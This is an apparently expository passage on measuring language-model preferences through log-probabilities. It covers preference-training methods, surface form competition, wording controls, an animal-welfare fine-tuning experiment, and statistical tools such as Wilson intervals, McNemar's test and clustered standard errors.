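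Filtering by CHES score worked well for refusals, but it discarded at least 85% of the pairs. Two other methods try to keep the pairs with similar responses and use them differently. ComPO, a method from 2025, makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each one raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update, so it aims for both changes separately instead of for a larger difference. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends ComPO and tests it on more models. The paper reports higher length-controlled win rates than existing methods, and changes in the log-probabilities of individual pairs that are consistent with less displacement. MixDPO (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026) also keeps the difficult pairs, and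 did better than both DPOP and DPO with a supervised term when training a Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback.

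## What log-probability measures besides preference

Benign displacement moves probability from one wording of an answer to another. Wording also affects scores before preference training. A response's log-probability depends both on how likely the model is to give that answer and on how likely it is to put the answer in those words, so the margin between two responses reflects differences in both.

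### Meaning and wording

If every text expresses exactly one message, its log-probability has two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log P_\theta(m \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y \mid m, x)$$

Here $m$ is the message that the response $y$ expresses, and $P_\theta(m \mid x)$ is the combined probability of all the texts that express it. The last term is the log of the share of that probability that goes to this particular wording. Suppose a user asks whether a plan is safe. The model answers no 60% of the time, in five equally likely wordings, and yes 20% of the time, always in the same words:

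| | Message | Share for this wording | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (one wording of "no") | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Alternative (the only wording of "yes") | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Contribution to the margin, in nats | +1.10 | -1.61 | -0.51 |

The model is three times as likely to answer no as yes, but it ranks the alternative above the target. If fine-tuning then teaches it to use the target's wording in half of its "no" answers, the target's probability rises to 0.30 and the margin becomes +0.41. The target now ranks first, although the model answers no as often as before.

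*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) draws a similar distinction for grammar. A good model should assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", because people named Cordelia are rare, although both sentences are grammatical. The paper therefore predicts that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences only within pairs that convey roughly the same message, and it tests its predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Measuring preference requires the opposite, holding the wording fixed while the message changes, which is harder because changing what a sentence means always changes some of its words.

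### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a model would be much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't an option. Because most of the probability of the right idea goes to "bathtub", "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

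According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition cannot change a model's choice when the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. For example, if the listed answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, the gap is 0.50 and the unlisted strings have only 0.10, so competition cannot change the choice. In the table above, the gap is 0.08 and the unlisted strings have 0.68, so it could. For chat responses of ordinary length, practically all the probability lies on texts outside the pair being compared, so this condition can never rule competition out.

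Holtzman and colleagues proposed subtracting a baseline, the answer's log-probability without the question:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\mathrm{domain}})$$

The string $x_{\mathrm{domain}}$ is a short stand-in for the prompt, such as the word "because" for questions about causes. "U.S. of A." is improbable after almost any question, so the subtraction removes most of its handicap. With the largest GPT-3 model, the percentages of correct answers were:

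| Benchmark | Sum | Average per token | Sum minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The baseline method was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets with this model, but it did badly on some of the others. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that wrong endings in HellaSwag are often strange in themselves. The baseline score reflects that strangeness, so subtracting it removes useful information.

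To test whether competition was the cause, they reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. Instead of scoring "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" after "The bar closed because", they scored the same statement about the bar closing after each cause. Only one string is scored, so no wordings compete. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about -16 to -20. In the reversed order, the same change left the score at about -12. The effect is clear for this question, but the overall accuracies are less convincing. After the reversal, ranking by summed score became more accurate in only four of the eight models and slightly less accurate in the two largest.

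Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, ran a more direct test. They trained one 1-billion-parameter English model on ordinary web text and another on text from the same collection that had been machine-translated into Spanish and back. The two models had access to much the same knowledge in different words. By summed score, the model trained on the original text did 2.3 percentage points better on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points better on HellaSwag. The researchers then gave every answer option up to six wordings and kept the highest score for each option. The gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the model trained on back-translated text did 1.3 points better. Wording therefore explains most of the original gaps, though the reversal on HellaSwag suggests that the correction is imprecise.

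Subtracting a baseline narrowed the gap between an English model and a Spanish one trained on a translation of the same text, but less than having the models write their own answers did. On ARC-Easy, the gap was 5.3 points when answers were scored by summed log-probability, 8.0 by average log-probability per token, 4.4 with the baseline subtracted, and 0.1 when the models wrote their own answers. Janeiro and colleagues found similar sensitivity to wording in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so it is not confined to small models.

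Rewording sometimes lowered accuracy. The English model did worse on ARC-Easy because rewording helped the wrong answers more than the right ones. The wrong answers had been easy to rule out because they were poorly worded. A preference pair can have the same flaw if the target scores higher only because the alternative is clumsily worded.

### Vocabulary and stance in animal-welfare texts

A 2026 experiment on writing about animal welfare shows how easily a change in vocabulary can be mistaken for a change of stance. The researchers wanted to know which features of training text move a model towards or away from concern for animals. They built 1,000 pairs of passages, each passage about 140 characters long, on 100 topics such as slaughter audits and laboratory animals. For each of ten features, they made 100 pairs in which one passage had the feature and the other lacked it. In one pair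 for moral vocabulary, the first passage described a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and the second described a "protocol" for doing so.

The researchers first measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, on animal-welfare questions after fine-tuning. Moral vocabulary and hedged language seemed to have strong effects, and the other eight features had none. But the passages with moral vocabulary also contained more words associated with animal welfare, such as "cruelty". When they rebuilt the pairs for these two features so that both versions shared nearly all such words, the differences almost vanished. The models had learned the vocabulary of the subject, which made any text on it more predictable.

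The researchers then switched to comparing fixed answers. They wrote 50 questions, each with a target answer that favoured animal welfare and an alternative that put other interests first. The two answers shared about seven animal-welfare words on average, and few such words appeared in only one of them. On octopus farming, for example, both answers describe octopuses as sentient and farming as harmful, but the target calls the practice "unethical and inhumane", while the alternative defends it by citing consumer demand. If training raises the log-probability of "sentient" by the same amount in both answers, the summed margin doesn't change. They used average scores to account for the remaining differences in length.

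They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on the 100 passages with each feature and, separately, on the 100 without it. With five random seeds, this made 200 fine-tuned models. Before any fine-tuning, both base models already ranked the target first in 48 of the 50 pairs. The preference rate had almost no room to rise, so the researchers relied on the mean margin. For Llama this was 0.774 before fine-tuning, and afterwards it included these values:

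| Feature | Trained on passages with it | Trained on passages without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.688 | 0.496 | +0.192 |
| Emotion words | 0.656 | 0.485 | +0.171 |
| Concrete sensory detail | 0.679 | 0.742 | -0.063 |
| Hedging | 0.663 | 0.805 | -0.142 |

Nine of the ten features made a statistically significant difference on Llama. Certainty, moral vocabulary, emotion words, evaluative claims, narrative structure, severe harm and immediacy all raised the margin. Hedging and concrete detail lowered it, and first-person writing made no clear difference. On Mistral, six features made a significant difference, and nine of the ten changed the margin in the same direction as on Llama. The researchers advise writers to assert a position instead of describing a scene neutrally.

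The differences of up to 0.19 compare one fine-tuned model with another, so they do not show whether training raised or lowered a model's margin from its starting point. Training Llama on confident passages lowered its mean margin from 0.774 to 0.688, and training it on tentative ones lowered it to 0.496. Confident writing therefore weakened Llama's support for the targets, but less than tentative writing did. Of the ten sets of passages with a feature, only those with moral vocabulary, evaluative claims or severe harm raised Llama's margin above its starting point. Mistral's margin was harder to lower, and passages with moral vocabulary raised it from 0.594 to 0.753.

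Even the lowest value in the table is well above zero, so the results are evidence of stronger or weaker support for the targets, not of a reversed stance, although a positive mean could hide a few reversals. The researchers did not have the models generate text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers users would see became more or less sympathetic to animals.

The answers also differ in sentence structure, despite their matched vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that the targets tend to be plain declarative sentences, while the alternatives more often concede a point and then qualify it. Hedged passages have a similar structure, with clauses that begin with "though". Training on them could raise the alternatives' scores by making that structure more familiar, without changing what the model favours. Certainty and hedging are also near opposites, so their results are not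 really separate findings.

Some alternatives are also awkward, perhaps because they had to reuse the target's words. One ends "medical benefits override that morally required phase-out". This awkwardness should mostly cancel out in a comparison of two fine-tuned models on the same pairs, but not in the count of 48 out of 50. That count is therefore weak evidence that the base models already favoured animal welfare.

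### Implicit rewards and token cues

Preference training can also change the score of particular words without a matching change for other words with the same meaning. A DPO-trained model can serve as its own reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the response's gain in log-probability over the reference model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this with an explicit reward model, which computes one number from the hidden embedding of the whole response. They trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same preference pairs and loss.

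In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For almost every paraphrased pair, training had moved the implicit models' margin towards the response that disagreed.

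The paper's theory explains part of this. When each response is a single token and training changes only the tokens' unembeddings, the softmax denominators cancel in the margin, leaving a difference between two logits. A DPO step therefore changes only the unembeddings of the two tokens in the pair. The margin between two tokens that never appeared in training does not change, so their implicit rewards are tied, no matter how close they are in meaning to the trained tokens.

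For longer responses, raising the probability of one response can lower the probability of its paraphrase. If "agree" and "concur" are both plausible at the same point in a sentence, raising the probability of "agree" there takes some away from "concur". An explicit reward model has no such competition, and it tends to give similar rewards to responses with similar hidden embeddings.

Razin and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. The percentages of pairs ranked correctly were:

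| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
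| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The mathematics results support the paper's argument best. Moving to a different benchmark in the same subject reduced the implicit models' accuracy to near chance but did not hurt the explicit models. The chat results are more mixed. The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones on reworded responses, but rewording lowered their accuracy by only 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models. When models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones also scored about 10 points higher, which the theory doesn't explain. Reliance on token cues is a weakness of implicit rewards, but explicit rewards do not generalize better everywhere.

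Another possible explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but never generated a correct one, so they had learned to rank routes without learning to write them.

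Dedicated reward models have a similar advantage on *RMGAP*, a benchmark from May 2026. Zhou and Li (2026) collected four responses to each request in different styles and wrote a separate prompt to suit each one. Each response is therefore right for its own prompts and wrong for those written for the other three. A score that ignored the prompt and always favoured the same style would be correct in exactly half of the comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model was right in 62.68%, and the DPO-trained model with the same backbone in 55.38%. The DPO model did worse in all four subject areas. Even the best of the 24 reward models tested was right in only 69.97% of comparisons.

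Dedicated reward models can also inherit biases from the language models they are built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Llama and on Gemma differ in how they score words related to agency (such as achievement) and communion (such as care). The log-probabilities of the underlying models differed in the same way.

The paper also notes that subtracting one model's log-probabilities from another's can produce large differences for very improbable tokens. A nonsense token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gains 6.9 nats, while a sensible one that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 gains only 0.69. To keep nonsense tokens from dominating, the researchers multiply each difference by the mean of the token's two probabilities, which gives the sensible token a score of 0.21 and the nonsense token practically zero.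 This works for single tokens, but a whole chat response is so improbable under any model that the weighting would reduce every difference to almost nothing.

### Controls for wording

Matching two responses in length and subject vocabulary rules out the simplest confounds, which are a general rise in token scores and a rise in the scores of subject words. Small formatting differences also need to be controlled. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) keeps the format consistent, starts answers with a space where the model would be likely to produce one, and repeats tests in several response formats. These controls don't equalize the words that express the stance or the grammar around them.

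Asking a question in both directions can separate a model's preference from a fixed bias toward particular words. Suppose a model assigns "Yes" a log-probability 1.4 nats higher than "No" when asked whether to ban a practice, and 0.6 nats higher when asked whether to allow it. If the bias toward "Yes" is equally strong in both cases, it is the average of the two margins, 1.0 nats, and the other 0.4 nats of the first margin is support for a ban. A researcher who asked only the first question would overstate that support by a factor of more than three.

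In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) use a similar reversal to test whether models understand who does what in a sentence. They give the model a sentence in which one person buys another a gift, compare the scores of two statements about who gave it, and then swap the people. They also vary the nouns, using names, labels such as "Name B" and ordinary words, because a word like "teacher" occurs more often with "teach" than with "learn". A model that relies on such associations will do well on some versions and badly on others.

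Using several paraphrases of each stance helps keep the result from depending on one wording. Each stance needs the same number of paraphrases, because the best of six scores is usually higher than the best of two. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points when Janeiro and colleagues used the best paraphrase for only the correct answers, and fell by about 12 when they did this for only the wrong answers. The paraphrases should also be similar in length if the scores are summed over tokens.

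Some spread in probability between paraphrases is expected because, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues, they are rarely identical in meaning and carry different amounts of information. After training, it matters more whether the margin shifts in the same direction for wordings that were not in the training data. The model in the controlled test by Razin and colleagues failed this check, although the shift in the trained wording looked perfect.

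A baseline without the prompt, which must be measured both before and after training, shows how much of a shift depends on the question. If the margin rises by 0.15 nats per token with the question and by 0.12 without it, only 0.03 is specific to the question, and the rest could be greater familiarity with the target's wording. But a full sentence such as "farming octopuses is wrong" expresses a stance even without the question, so a model that had come to favour that stance might score the sentence higher in both cases. Subtracting the baseline would then remove part of the real effect, so it is safer to report both numbers than the difference alone.

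Fine-tuning the model on the same number of passages, of similar length but about an unrelated subject, shows what fine-tuning does regardless of content. The animal-welfare experiment had no such control. Effects common to both fine-tunes cancel out when passages with and without a feature are compared, but they remain in the drops below Llama's starting margin. The researchers suggest that training on 100 short passages about a narrow subject eroded a disposition learned from a vast and varied body of text. The drops could equally come from any brief fine-tuning, and training on 100 passages about railway maintenance, for example, would help to tell the two explanations apart. A further fine-tune on passages with the same vocabulary but the opposite stance would test the effect of the words themselves. If texts for and against animal welfare both raised the margin, the model would have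 learned something about the words or style they share, and the rise could not count as support for the stance.

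## Confidence intervals for a preference rate and its change

Even in a well-controlled experiment, a small rise in the margin or the preference rate may be due to chance, through which pairs the researcher wrote or which random seed the training used. A confidence interval estimates how large these chance effects are likely to be, but it covers only the source of chance included in its calculation.

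### Where the uncertainty comes from

Teacher forcing involves no sampling of text, so scoring the same response twice with the same model should give the same number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Using the model's probabilities directly removes the second part. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, this cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds compared with grading one generated answer per question.

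A researcher who cares only about how a model ranks 50 particular pairs can count its preferences and needs no interval for the choice of pairs. But most researchers want to draw conclusions about a wider range of questions, so Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a large, unseen population. Hand-written pairs aren't really random draws, and no interval can correct for a subject that the writer left out.

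Training adds another source of randomness. The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce slightly different models.

Finally, computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how the software batches texts. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a single logit of that size can change a token's log-probability by several hundredths of a nat. This rarely matters when a margin is 2 nats, but it can reverse a near tie. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how much a model can be compressed before its decisions change, measures this noise by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders and counting the flips. The same check works for preference pairs. If rerunning an unchanged model flips 3 pairs in 500,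 then 4 flips after training are little evidence that training changed the model's preferences.

### An interval for one rate

The textbook interval for a proportion is the Wald interval. For a preference rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the 95% version is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much the rate would vary from one random set of pairs to another. If researchers repeated the measurement on many new sets of pairs, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

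In the animal-welfare experiment described earlier, from *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), both base models ranked the target first in 48 of 50 pairs. The rate is 0.96 and the standard error is 0.0277, so the Wald interval runs from 0.906 to 1.014, even though a rate can't exceed 1. The upper limit also exceeds 1 at 47 and 49 out of 50. At 50 out of 50, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the rate were certain.

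The trouble is that the Wald formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate, which is unreliable near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval instead contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from $p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

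For 48 of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0.865 to 0.989. To check the lower limit, suppose the true rate is 0.865. The standard error of the observed rate is then 0.048, and 0.865 plus 1.96 times 0.048 is 0.96, the rate observed. For 50 of 50, the interval runs from 0.929 to 1.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals by simulation. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald interval for large samples. They drew true accuracies at random, generated 80,000 sets of between 3 and 100 answers, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 answers, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer answers it did worse. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 48 of 50, the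 Bayesian interval is 0.865 to 0.988, almost the same as Wilson's.

Miller had recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem a few months earlier. The two papers hardly conflict for tests with thousands of questions, but many sets of preference pairs are much smaller. For a single rate, the Wilson interval is as easy to compute as the Wald interval and no worse for large samples, so there is little reason to use the Wald interval.

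### Comparing before and after on the same pairs

Suppose a researcher scores 500 pairs before and after training. The target ranks first in 260 pairs before (52%) and in 280 after (56%), a rise of 4 points. The pairs divide up like this:

| | Target first after | Alternative first after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first before | 235 | 25 | 260 |
| Alternative first before | 45 | 195 | 240 |
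| Total | 280 | 220 | 500 |

The rise comes from 45 flips towards the target and 25 away from it. The other 430 pairs kept their ranking. Give each pair a value of +1 for a flip towards the target, -1 for a flip away and 0 for no flip. The change in the rate is the mean of these values, and its paired 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $b$ is the number of flips towards the target and $c$ the number away. With $b = 45$ and $c = 25$, the standard error is 1.66 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points.

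A researcher who had only the two rates might treat them as coming from separate samples and combine their standard errors:

$$0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{500} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{500}}$$

This gives -2.2 to 10.2 points, which includes zero. The interval is too wide because it accounts for possible differences in difficulty between two sets of pairs, but both models scored the same set. The paired interval is narrower because a pair that favours the target before training usually still does so afterwards (the correlation here is 0.72). Two separate samples would need about 1,800 pairs each to give an equally narrow interval.

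For the same reason, overlapping intervals around the two rates don't show that nothing changed. The Wilson intervals are 47.6% to 56.3% before training and 51.6% to 60.3% after. They overlap by nearly 5 points, but the paired interval for the change excludes zero.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether the flips are more lopsided than chance would explain. If training had no overall tendency to favour either response, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test compares

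$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For 45 flips against 25, the statistic is 400/70, or 5.71, and the p-value is 0.017. A fair coin would therefore give a split at least this uneven about 1.7% of the time. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 0.02, and is the safer choice when there are few flips.

The test doesn't use the 430 pairs that kept their ranking. It is equivalent to putting a Wilson interval around the share of flips that went towards the target and checking whether the interval includes one half. Here that share is 45 of 70, or 64%, and the interval runs from 53% to 75%.

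A test of legal reasoning shows why the flips are worth publishing. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model and reported its ranking accuracy with Wilson intervals. On US bar exam questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% (47 to 65) to 60.7% (52 to 69). These percentages match 66 and 71 correct answers out of 117, a net gain of five. The evidence for a real improvement would be strongest if five answers flipped to correct and none flipped away, but the exact p-value would still be 0.0625. Any flips away from the correct answer would weaken the evidence, so the gain could easily be chance.

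### Flips that cancel

The change in the rate depends on $b - c$, so it can be zero even when many rankings have changed. If 45 of the 500 pairs had flipped in each direction, the preference rate would still be 52% and McNemar's test would detect no change in the rate, even though training had reversed the model's preference on 18% of the pairs.

This kind of cancellation is common when developers compress models by storing their weights with fewer bits. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found compressed models whose accuracy was within 2 points of the original's, even though up to 13.6% of their answers had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Changes were most common where the model's top two options had been close in probability. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model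 and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

Preference training can do the same. On yes-or-no questions about US housing law, the Ministral model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before DPO it nearly always chose "Yes", so it was right on every question whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others. Afterwards it was right on 60.7% of the yes questions and 74.2% of the no questions. Training thus turned 39% of the yes questions from right to wrong, a loss the overall gain conceals. (Those two figures imply an overall accuracy nearer 67% than 70%, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the pattern is clear.)

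A result of "no significant change" is also weak evidence that a preference stayed the same, because a small test may simply be unable to detect a change. With 500 pairs, of which 14% flip, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a true change in the rate only if it is about 4.7 points or more. Someone who wants to show that training left the rate alone should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 2 points either way, and check that the 90% interval for the change lies entirely inside it. Singh gives the number of items this needs, for an 80% chance of success when the true change is zero:

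$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of pairs that flip and $m$ is the tolerance. With 14% flips and a tolerance of 2 points, the test needs 2,164 pairs. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. Even with enough pairs, the test can show only that the preference rate is stable, because flips in opposite directions may cancel out.

### Intervals for the mean margin shift

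The margin shift is a number for each pair, so its mean has a simpler interval. With shifts $s_1, \dots, s_n$, mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\mathrm{SD}(s)$, the paired t-interval is

$$\bar s \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}(s)}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It is about 1.96 for large samples and larger for small ones, because a few values give a poor estimate of the spread. The five invented pairs used earlier to illustrate rankings had shifts of 5, 8, 5, 9 and 20 nats, with a mean of 9.4 and a standard deviation of 6.2. The multiplier for five values is 2.78, so the interval runs from 1.7 to 17.1 nats.

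To get a 95% bootstrap interval, a computer draws $n$ pairs at random from the $n$ in the data, with repeats allowed, computes their mean shift, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep a pair's scores before and after training together. Similarly, when Kong and Li (2026) compare two systems in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, they use the same resampled pairs for both in each of 2,000 draws.

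The bootstrap is useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the median shift or the difference between two percentiles. It does badly on small samples, although some researchers use it for them. For the five shifts above it gives 5.6 to 14.8 nats, much narrower than the t-interval, because five values are too few to estimate how far a sixth might fall from the rest. Bowyer and colleagues also found bootstrap intervals too narrow in small samples.

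A very small shift can be highly statistically significant. Suppose training raises the average margin by 0.010 nats per token across 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.020. The confidence interval is 0.008 to 0.012, and the mean is 11 standard errors above zero. If every old margin was at least 0.1 from zero and no shift was that large, then no ranking changed. The p-value shows that training reliably moved the scores, but the average shift was at most a tenth the size of any old margin. It might reflect a general change in how the model scores a certain style. A researcher should therefore judge the shift by its size relative to the old margins, and use the interval to report the precision of the estimate.

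The rate is less sensitive than the mean margin because it keeps only the sign of each margin. Miller's argument against setting the sampling temperature to zero to reduce noise involves a similar loss. If a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, its variance is 1/12, but rounding each probability to right or wrong raises the variance to 1/4. However, the rate counts each pair equally, so a few pairs with very large shifts can't dominate it as they can the mean margin.

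### Pairs that share a prompt or template

All the intervals so far assume that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. A dataset with four responses to each prompt yields up to six pairs per prompt, and researchers often make several pairs by filling in the same template. If training changes how the model handles one prompt, it may flip several related pairs at once, and these shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

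Suppose the pairs come in groups of $V$, and let $\rho$ be the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results are within a group. The ordinary standard error is then too small by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (V-1)\rho}$$

If the 500 pairs came from 50 templates with ten pairs each, and the changes within a template had a correlation of 0.1, this factor would be 1.38. The interval for the change in the preference rate, 0.7 to 7.3 points, would widen to -0.5 to 8.5 points, and the change would no longer be significant.

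With the scores for every pair, a researcher can compute the clustered standard error directly. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses this form, with $d_i$ as the change on item $i$, $\bar d$ as the mean change and $G$ as the number of groups:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{c=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The formula sums the changes within each group and then squares each sum. Ten pairs that flip together therefore add about 100 to the total, while ten unrelated flips add about 10. The study applied the formula to a model trained in several rounds and tested on 889 items from 25 templates. In the third round, the average gain was 5.7 points, but the clustered interval excluded zero in only one of four training runs.

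The effect of clustering on standard errors varies widely. Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10 times the ordinary ones on one reading test, 1.88 times on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times on another reading test. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in 200 groups of six pairs, and accounting for the groups widened its confidence intervals by 11% to 27%.

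Zhang and Sarkar (2026) found a much larger effect in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, which tested how many steps ahead models reason in simple games. They ran each combination of game, opponent and condition 20 times per model. Resampling whole combinations instead of single trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1, and the interval for all models together by a factor of 7.6. By the formula above, a factor of 4.1 with groups of 20 means a correlation of about 0.83, so most of the repeat trials added little information. Repeatedly scoring a fixed pair under teacher forcing would add none, because it lacks the randomness introduced when models generate their answers, as they did in that study.

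Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. In the ten-template sets, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Widening the ordinary intervals using an estimate of $\rho$ from separate earlier data gave 93% coverage. Someone writing new preference pairs can most easily reduce these problems by using more prompts and fewer variants of each.

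### Training seeds

An interval computed over pairs describes one trained model, so it doesn't show whether training again would have the same effect. Suppose five runs with different seeds change the preference rate by +4.0, +1.2, +5.6, -0.4 and +3.1 points. The mean is 2.7 points and its standard error is 1.05. With five values, the t multiplier is 2.78 and the 95% interval is -0.2 to 5.6 points. Using 1.96 instead would give 0.6 to 4.8, which excludes zero. A researcher who published only the first run would report a clear gain. With three seeds, the number Chen and colleagues used in their experiment on flips, the multiplier is 4.30.

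When 500 pairs are scored under five seeds, each pair appears five times, so treating the results as 2,500 independent pairs would be wrong. Averaging each pair's results over the seeds avoids this error.

The choice of random seed can affect a result more than the difference under study. Singh compared two compression methods that choose how to round a model's weights by running the model on a small sample of text. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method did better.

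For each writing feature, Brazilek and Dunn ran a paired t-test on five differences in mean margin, one per seed, between models trained with and without the feature. The p-values show that the differences would probably recur with new seeds. But the 50 questions and the training passages were the same every time, so the p-values don't account for the chance that a different 50 questions might have given a different answer. For one of its tests, *The Frontier Must Grow* gives an interval that covers both the choice of templates and the variation between training runs.

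### Ceilings and multiple comparisons

When the preference rate is already 48 in 50, an exact McNemar test cannot detect an increase at the 0.05 level. Only two pairs can flip towards the target, and even if both did and none flipped away, the p-value would be 0.5. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six flips, even if all are in the same direction. The test can still detect a fall in the rate. The mean margin has no such ceiling, but a better remedy for the rate is to add pairs on which the model starts out closer to evenly divided.

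Running many tests makes a false positive more likely. Brazilek and Dunn tested ten features on two models, for a total of 20 tests. If none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. They found 15 p-values below 0.05, far more than the one expected by chance, but some of the weaker results may still be false positives.

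Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Applied to the published p-values, it leaves 12 of the 15 results significant: all nine for Llama, and Mistral's results for severe harm, immediacy and concrete detail. Mistral's results for hedging (p = 0.009), narrative structure (p = 0.02) and moral vocabulary (p = 0.049) are no longer significant.

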